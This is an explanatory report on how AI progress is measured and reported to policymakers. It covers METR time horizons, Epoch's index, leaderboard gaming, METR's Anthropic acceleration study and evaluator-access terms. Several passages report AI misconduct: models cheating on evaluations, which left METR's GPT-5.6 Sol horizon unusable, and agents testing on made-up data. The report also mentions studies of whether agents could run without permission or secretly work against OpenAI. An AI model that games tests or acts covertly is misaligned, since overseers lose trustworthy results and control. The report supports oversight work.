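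He illustrates this with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose time horizons were 293 and 719 minutes, a difference of 426 minutes. If an hour of time horizon were a fixed amount of capability, this one version update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which nobody believes. Using time horizons at 80% success, the update would still be 40% as large as all earlier progress combined.

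Epoch's capabilities index, the ECI, would avoid that absurd result, but its points aren't equal units either. Epoch has to assume a particular S-shaped curve linking ability to test scores, which determines the spacing between models. Other curves fit the scores about equally well and would space the models differently, though the overall picture would look much the same. Lewis sees METR's steep curve and Epoch's gentle line as the same trend plotted on different y-axes. He finds that a model's horizon on METR's suite roughly doubles with every six percentage points added to its total score, so steady gains in score appear as exponential growth in hours.

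Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in AI's time horizon comes from the human times used to measure it. The time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them. An adult recalls 7 × 8 in a second, while a child who hasn't learned the times tables may need a minute. That adult might need weeks of study to solve a problem from a mathematics doctorate that takes a doctoral student an hour, but we don't usually conclude that the student is hundreds of times cleverer. If human times rise this steeply, a steady improvement in AI would make its time horizon grow exponentially.

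A related objection is that the exponential comes from the formula. A METR employee, speaking personally in the comments on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, answered that many curves give the same trend on METR's tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) offers some support from mathematics puzzles, where two formulas ranked models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. It also cautions that a horizon summarises results on one benchmark and isn't a fixed property of the model.

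Lewis would accept most of this, since he agrees that the hours are a real finding. He objects to treating them as a measure of "capability". A practical reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so they may care more about whether an AI can take on jobs twice as long than about any abstract unit of intelligence. Lewis concedes some of this point and considers economic measures the least bad option, because people know what a dollar is worth.

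In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing to keep their coding agents for three months. In a separate question about headcount, the median answer was 40% of the team. The researchers evidently find the agents useful, even though the agents succeed at only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt. However, the researchers work for the company that sells the agents, which may have influenced their answers.

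### What this does to talk of acceleration

Claims that AI progress is speeding up depend especially on equal units of measurement. A car's speedometer can show acceleration because every kilometre is the same length. If each point on an AI scale represents less progress as models improve, steady progress will look like acceleration.

Lewis thinks this may have happened in 2024, when both the time horizon and the ECI turned upwards. At about that point, the best models were moving from METR's one-step tasks to tasks with many steps, where the same improvement looks much larger. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks goes up by five points, but its chance of completing a 20-step task, in which every step must go right, triples from 12% (0.9²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰).

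The ECI may have a similar problem where newer benchmarks join older ones. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new "reasoning" models. Lewis found the new benchmarks about one and a half times as sensitive to differences between models as the older ones. If he is right, the two measures shared a fault, so the acceleration in one didn't confirm the acceleration in the other.

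Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may be more sensitive, and Epoch's method may correctly allow for this. His explanation also concerns 2024, while the more worrying claims are about later progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A fault in the 2024 tests can't directly explain that, though METR's estimate relies on a benchmark index whose units raise the same doubts.

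OpenAI's figures suggest a change much smaller than a doubling. On its internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is 17% more than Epoch's own figure of 14, which is measured from late 2024. The periods and models differ, so both results could be right, but a legislator who asks whether AI is accelerating will get a different answer depending on whose index the witness uses.

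### Thirty-three times too long?

The sharpest conflict is between benchmark results and data on work inside AI companies. Naam compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research tasks. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

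OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's S-shaped curve has two unknowns, so two success rates are enough to fit it. Taking 2.8 hours as the middle of the two-to-four-hour group and 5.7 hours as the middle of the four-to-eight-hour group gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
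| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The last column also fits his complaint that reliable performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the forecasts imply. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents doubled their horizon about every five months, close to METR's pace. At 80%, the doubling time would be about 19 months. Both rows come from the same four numbers, so someone could cite the 50% row to alarm a committee or the 80% row to reassure it.

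The 80% row needs caution because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. It is also sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam's critics have raised. Researchers sometimes give an agent a task that contains a wrong assumption or depends on a broken system. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were like that, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes. If Naam's 33-fold figure also starts from 12 minutes, his benchmark estimate for comparable models is about 6.6 hours, and the gap would shrink to nine-fold, which is still large.

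The other half of the comparison is weaker because Naam converts models' ECI scores into hours instead of using METR's measurements. This assumes that the relationship between scores and hours holds for models that METR hasn't measured well. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours on its old suite as unreliable, even at 50% success. The 33-fold gap therefore shows what can go wrong when people extrapolate from the chart, not that METR's published figures were 33 times too high.

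OpenAI also warned that its success rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The table overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, and understates it if they began delegating harder ones. The averages combine very different kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

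Google's account is consistent with Naam's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of it. That same autumn, METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Anthropic may be ahead, or the companies may mean different things by acceleration. A single industry-wide figure would hide this disagreement.

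Epoch's own index has the same problem. It rates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equal, despite the 17-point gap between them on its staff's work. Six models and one employer's tasks are too few to establish which result is more typical. But a government agency choosing between the two models would learn far more from trying them on its own work than from the index.

AI looked even less capable in a test of open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology in August 2026, describes an experiment in which a Princeton-led team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data, and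 left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had produced the write-ups and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the agents failed at choosing what to pursue and when to turn back, which tests with automatic scoring hardly measure.

### The programmers who slowed down

METR found a conflict between its own measures in 2025. By that spring, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, which suggested that they could save programmers a lot of time. To test this, METR recruited 16 experienced developers and had them list 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, though they thought it had saved them time.

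Both findings can be correct. METR's horizon compares AI with people who are new to a project, and these developers had worked on theirs for years. The "one-hour task" that a model could complete in half of its attempts was perhaps three to 12 minutes of work for a maintainer, based on Kwa and colleagues' comparison of contractors with maintainers. For a task that short, writing instructions, waiting and checking the answer can easily take more time than the AI saves.

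Passing an automatic test is also easier than satisfying a colleague. In March 2026 METR published a note showing that maintainers wouldn't accept many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. A developer who receives such a change still has to fix it or discard it.

The slowdown finding was soon out of date, but it was hard to replace. METR ran a larger study in late 2025, with 57 developers, and concluded that newer models did speed people up. But it also told donors in its February 2026 report that the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. Others were running several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a useful measure.

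Holding back tasks that AI would speed up makes the measured time saving too small. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time on half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 17%. For this reason, METR thought the true speed-up was larger than its raw data indicated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic analysis of AI research, leaves out the 57-developer data because of the selection problem and unreliable time reports.

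The best-designed trial of AI's usefulness to programmers gave a clear answer about early 2025 and then stopped working, partly because the tools had improved. The time horizon could still be measured for another year. An official who relied on the trial would have believed that AI slowed programmers down long after it no longer did, while relying on the time horizon would have meant expecting a benefit before it existed.

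### When companies aim at the number

Goodhart's law is easiest to see in user rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking by users' votes, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Trying more versions raises the top score even if none is better than the rest. Suppose the 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each one's rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The luckiest would, on average, score about 20 points above its true level. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes, so luck alone gives a fairly small advantage. Further votes after release should also gradually remove it.

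A company gains more by learning what voters like. If people prefer cheerful, well-formatted answers, a company that tests versions privately will find the one that gives such answers, and that version's advantage will last. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In their experiments, training on even a limited amount of this data improved results on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the model Meta released.

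LMArena disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for companies to find out which version people prefer. That defence is reasonable if people use the ranking to choose a chatbot, but weak if governments treat a high rank as a sign of national AI strength, as some American commentators did when Kimi K3 came out. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, so they had a motive to criticise it but also practical experience of being at a disadvantage.

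A developer could raise a model's METR time horizon by training it on the kinds of task in METR's suite, even if the training did not make it any better at long jobs in particular. *How to game the METR plot* shows that anyone can roughly reproduce METR's trend from each model's overall success rate and the lengths of the tasks. It makes little difference whether a model passes the long tasks or the short ones. No public evidence shows that developers have trained models specifically to raise their time horizons.

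METR's time horizon can rise faster than AI models' general ability even if companies aren't thinking about METR and nobody cheats. Companies concentrate their training on work that a computer can check, and METR chooses the same kind of task because it is easy to score. Goodhart's law usually describes people who pursue a measure, but here the overlap arises because companies and METR favor the same kind of task for similar reasons.

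Models that cheat on evaluations are a more immediate problem. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Even if nobody planned the cheating, it left METR without a usable figure.

### False alarm and false comfort

Fithian and Nguyen credit the time-horizon chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. If campaigners and governments use the same chart, its errors will affect both. As far as public accounts show, nobody has traced a bad law to a misread time horizon.

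Policymakers could raise a false alarm if they treat a software result as a forecast for the whole economy. A labour minister who reads that AI can do 12-hour tasks might rush to retrain workers whose jobs AI can't yet do, or tax an automation boom that hasn't arrived. Besides wasting money, this could lead voters who have heard too many false warnings to ignore the next one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark, but they were still useless for most tasks.

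A number that hardly moves can falsely reassure policymakers. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies share a measure called perplexity to inform safety standards. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its initial training, before the company trains it further to reason and follow instructions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the disclosure but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, score much the same. Over that period, METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have seen almost no progress while models learned to do tasks about 90 times as long.

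A forecast can also give false comfort. In an explainer written when Opus 4.6 led the chart, Fox expected week-long tasks in 2028 if the old trend continued. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, a 16-hour horizon in May would have grown to 40 hours, a full working week, by about the end of September 2026. A government that had timed its preparations to Fox's date would have been more than a year late. Fox warned that progress might be speeding up, but people tend to remember a forecast's date better than its caveats.

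The same number can also overstate AI capability for one ministry and understate it for another, because they need different success rates. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that real jobs often require success at least 95% of the time, a level at which the horizon is far shorter than at 50%. An attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt really has a one-in-ten chance and the defenders don't react, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). A 50% horizon therefore overstates how well AI could automate a hospital's records, and may understate the threat that hackers using AI pose to the same hospital.

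### The case for one number anyway

Fox argues that a policymaker with time to follow only one indicator should follow METR's chart. The chart covers mostly software, which he considers partly a strength. If AI ever takes over the work of improving AI, much of that work will be programming, so progress in software should give early warning. He also advises watching the slope rather than the latest point, which fits the statistical evidence well.

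People remember the chart, and a committee is probably better informed by one imperfect trend it remembers than by ten good ones it has forgotten. The chart also goes back to 2019, while most benchmarks last at most a few years before models score too high for them to measure further progress. Nguyen and Fithian mention that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air that helped to make climate change a political issue. The Keeling curve shows a rise year after year on the same scale, even though it can't be used to work out how much a flood will cost.

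A single number is a less reliable measure of AI progress than of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide has a physical unit, and the instruments that measure it stay in range as its concentration changes. METR has had to revise its set of tasks twice, and some of the apparent change in the pace of AI progress comes from those revisions.

Critics could find such faults because METR published so much. Witkin worked from its code repository, and Nguyen and Fithian from its public results. Someone who distrusts the horizon can recalculate it, which is harder with a company's internal success rates. UK AISI applied the method to its own hacking tasks, and its revised estimate of the doubling time, 4.7 months, is close to METR's. Because that estimate came from different tasks and different staff, it supports the trend better than any defence of the original data could.

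The chart is worth keeping as the main indicator of how fast AI is improving at software tasks that a computer can check, but it isn't enough to determine how much more capable one model is than another, or whether AI can do a particular job. The chart's popularity makes this worse, because attention and money go to the measure people already know. The trial with real programmers gave the most surprising result, but METR's larger follow-up didn't produce a reliable figure.

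## How much can outsiders learn and publish about unreleased models?

METR's time-horizon chart and Epoch's index mostly cover models the public can use, but AI companies also have stronger ones. A company can finish training a model, use it for its own research and release it months later, or never. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Anthropic had released none of them by early November, when METR described them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

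If the delay before release stays the same, public tests show the full change of pace, but late. If the delay grows, an increase in pace also looks smaller than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's best internal score has been rising by 15 points a year and starts rising by 30. Over the next 12 months, the delay grows from two months to six. The internal score rises by 30 points, but the score of the best public model rises by only 17.5, because that model is two months old at the start and six months old at the end. An outsider would think the pace had increased by a sixth, when it had doubled.

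A milder version of this happened at Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models' scores rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend, though someone who saw only the public models could have believed it was. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated the company's acceleration at 1.7-fold. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was 1.9-fold because it included newer, unreleased models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford adds that companies run their models with far more computing power than customers can afford, so even a released model may achieve more inside the company.

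### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

The 1.9-fold estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. METR is concerned that if AI greatly accelerates its own development, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly.

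METR got most of the data it asked for, including benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute (the computation used to train models), figures on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration collected data for METR, did some analysis and commented on METR's work. METR probably couldn't have understood the data without them, but this meant relying on people it was studying.

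Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis from earlier in the year, reports that Anthropic's scores had been rising by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 afterwards, a ratio of 1.86. "Twice as fast" therefore means that scores rise by roughly 29 points a year instead of 15 or 16, not that the models are twice as good.

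In the same analysis, the ratio can depend heavily on where the analyst divides the record. Starting the new trend at Opus 4.6, only a few months later, raised the ratio from 1.86 to 4.3 because so few models came after the dividing line. METR's estimate is much steadier because it uses a full year of models after its own dividing line.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

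### Why METR credits AI

METR had Anthropic's compute records and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not explain the acceleration. More compute usually makes models better, but it would have had to grow faster than before to speed up progress. A common rule of thumb is that multiplying compute by the same factor gives the same gain each time. If a company's compute had been growing fourfold every year, another fourfold increase would support only the old pace. Doubling the pace through compute alone would take a 16-fold increase (4 × 4) in a year.

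METR then needed another cause that had grown enough to explain the acceleration. It had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research tends to get harder and depends on growing compute. Anthropic's use of AI in research was the natural candidate, and METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It estimated, with high uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI supplied about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without it Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

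AI contributed mostly by helping researchers rather than doing research by itself. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out an alternative. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was more plausible that Anthropic had simply built a much larger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A larger model would bring later gains forward, and the pace would then fall back. Newer evidence counts against this as a full explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, and the estimated acceleration rose when METR added the models that came after Mythos, whereas a one-off jump should have faded.

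METR's staff don't seem to have found what they hoped for or expected. Mowshowitz reports that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

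METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Suppose writing code takes up 60% of a project and AI makes that part 12 times faster. Coding then takes 5% of the original project time, but the other work still takes 40%, so the whole project goes only about 2.2 times faster. The gain is smaller if the team then has to wait for computers to run its experiments. A company could therefore correctly report a 12-fold gain in coding productivity when its overall progress has only doubled.

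Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking, which the essay describes as very unlikely. A literal 12-fold gain would fit 96 hours of work, or more than two working weeks, into an eight-hour day.

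In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey used in a risk report. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and a finer range of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Measuring output can be misleading too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this "almost certainly" overstates the true productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

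### How the estimate could be wrong

The index consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader, messier work, such as choosing a research direction, and says it may therefore have overestimated progress.

The size of the increase also depends on the comparison period. METR thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look impressive. In the figures from earlier in the year, the pace rose from 15.5 points to 28.8, an increase of 86%. If a normal pace were 20 points, the increase over it would be only 44%.

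But METR's estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world impact grew. As AI takes over more research tasks, it could speed up progress further. METR found no significant limit in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible limits had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Its staff also disagreed, and the twofold estimate is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

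### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could publish its high-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version omits the analysis of what might slow progress down, a detailed account of the data METR received, and METR's more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

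In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they contained.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

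The roadmap argument is serious. If a training method has doubled Anthropic's pace, a rival could copy it from a detailed explanation of the acceleration. The argument also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public and had trade secrets to protect. Outsiders can't tell how many of the deletions served safety rather than business.

Because of redactions, the public can see the study's conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's index draws partly on internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot recalculate the 1.9 figure, and readers have to take the 80% attributed to AI almost entirely on trust. METR acknowledges in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal and that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.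 An economist who read the same files might have put AI's share at 50%.

Outside access was still valuable. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that ran to 186 pages with its accompanying documents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. METR read both the public report and a private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No one could have learned that from the public report alone.

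### How the result was reported

The Associated Press story opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, amid its chief executive's calls to slow down. It did not limit this claim to "well specified tasks" until several paragraphs later. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an early version of the story, reported METR's main caveats, including the disagreement within METR's team, but changed one of them. METR had suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow. The story said instead that Anthropic might have understated that progress, which sounds like an accusation of misreporting.

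METR's study can't show whether Anthropic acted on the call to slow down by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He published the essay containing that call on 12 September 2026, but METR was measuring growth since October 2025, and most of the acceleration came before the essay. In its headline, Infobae contrasted the findings with the call and said that Anthropic hadn't slowed down.

Commentators went further than the news reports. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put AI less than a year from improving itself without human help. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra's claim doesn't depend on a forecast,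 because it compares the present pace with that threshold.

Patrick Wood used the study more strangely in his editor's note above the German reprint, where he shortened the doubling time of his own "AI capability multiplier" from 3.1 months to 3.0, remarking that METR had used the word "acceleration" 153 times.

### Four companies at once

METR had tried a broader and shallower approach earlier in the year. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wrote each company a private report on that company's internal models and use of AI, then combined the results in a public one.

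METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to work out how to mimic sunlight. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding a complex program without seeing its source code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

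The report assessed companies at a point in time, rather than one model at its release. METR told its donors that this approach was much more promising for assessing risks from misaligned AI. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and a test on launch day comes too late to assess the risks during those months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

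The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until a company had approved its own information for inclusion, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers wouldn't know. Companies could also remove or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

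METR acknowledges that, because it needed the companies' cooperation, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, because a legislator might want to know which of the four companies had the worst problem. One reader commented under the summary that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need its evaluation.

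METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Six months later, it learned far more about a single company but could publish much less of its evidence. Although the two projects asked different questions, the contrast suggests that deeper access can make a public report harder to check, since the most informative data is often what a company most wants to keep private.

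### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, both companies announced terms for evaluators who would work inside them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR was separate from the acceleration study, which had begun earlier. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open.

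| | METR at Anthropic | Four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Assessors publish independently, but findings from staff conversations need confirmation |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute it in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Delay | Reuters mentions none | OpenAI can request one |
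| Scope | Broad, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A separate subject for each group, agreed in advance |

The entry on delay at OpenAI comes from the company's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, and lists the kinds of material Anthropic can remove, including details of model architecture. These terms seem to restrict Anthropic more than those of the acceleration study, which let it remove anything non-public. It is unclear whether an explanation of what makes Anthropic's research faster would count as architecture, and METR's first report under the new terms will be a good test. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and limits of its work.

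METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. Evaluators in the middle of its three tiers see less but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan for employee-level access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* shows in detail that the agreements of 16 November were much narrower. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and will publish two reports. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares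 to contract work.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey that included internal incidents. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The rule about conversations may matter more. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but a problem known only to a few employees may stay private. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

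Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, so they know how such arrangements work in practice, though they have reason to be angry with OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's project extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

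### What METR wants companies to disclose

The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's *A proposal for better informing the public* reflects a similar aim. METR wants the public to be able to answer basic questions, including how fast capabilities are advancing inside companies and how much of that is due to AI. The acceleration study was an attempt to answer these questions for one company.

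PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises an earlier proposal by METR that developers share more about how they train their models and what those models can do, even if they never release them. METR acknowledged that a company that must disclose all the risks it finds may stop looking for them, and that disclosure may help competitors.

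Outside evaluators partly answer the first objection, because they can discover what a company avoids looking for. This works only if the evaluators choose what to test, which is why the narrow scope of OpenAI's agreements matters. Required tests on a fixed schedule would also help, though a company could still neglect risks that the tests don't cover.

The second objection is harder to answer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security. It asks companies to publish their policies for deciding when to build more powerful models, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing risks from internal use, but not to share everything. It also calls for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because a published policy is of little use if nobody can safely report that the company is ignoring it. A rival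 would learn very little from such a policy, but a legislator couldn't use it to find out how fast the company is moving. A person familiar with past dealings between companies and evaluators also told Reuters that the information needed to judge a risk can be what a company regards as its intellectual property.

METR's earlier proposal therefore included tiers of disclosure, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The full acceleration report is an obvious candidate for such restricted sharing. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see it and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion of a subpoena. A committee could then question METR's reasoning about what caused the speed-up without revealing those causes to rivals who might copy them. Voters would still have to take the conclusion on trust, but they could rely on the committee's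 judgment as well as METR's.

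## How can results be reported so that policymakers are not misled?

Evaluators decide what goes into the headline figure, which is the part people copy, but they can't stop a newspaper or a minister's office from shortening the rest of their findings. METR had already published most of the facts that people later got wrong about its chart, but they were elsewhere on its website, so screenshots of the chart left them out.

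### Six practices and what they cost

| Practice | Fault it corrects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show several indicators side by side | One number stands for all AI progress | More to read; people can pick the indicator they like |
| Put the interval in the headline figure | Small differences between models look real | A duller headline and perhaps some lost trust |
| Report more than one success rate | Readers mistake even odds for reliability | High success rates need many more tasks |
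| Say plainly which tasks the models did | A software result becomes a claim about all work | The finding looks narrower |
| Date and number each version, and list corrections | Old figures keep circulating; a new test looks like a new trend | Evaluators have to rerun older models |
| Say who paid and who could redact | Readers can't judge independence | Opponents get an easy way to dismiss the result |

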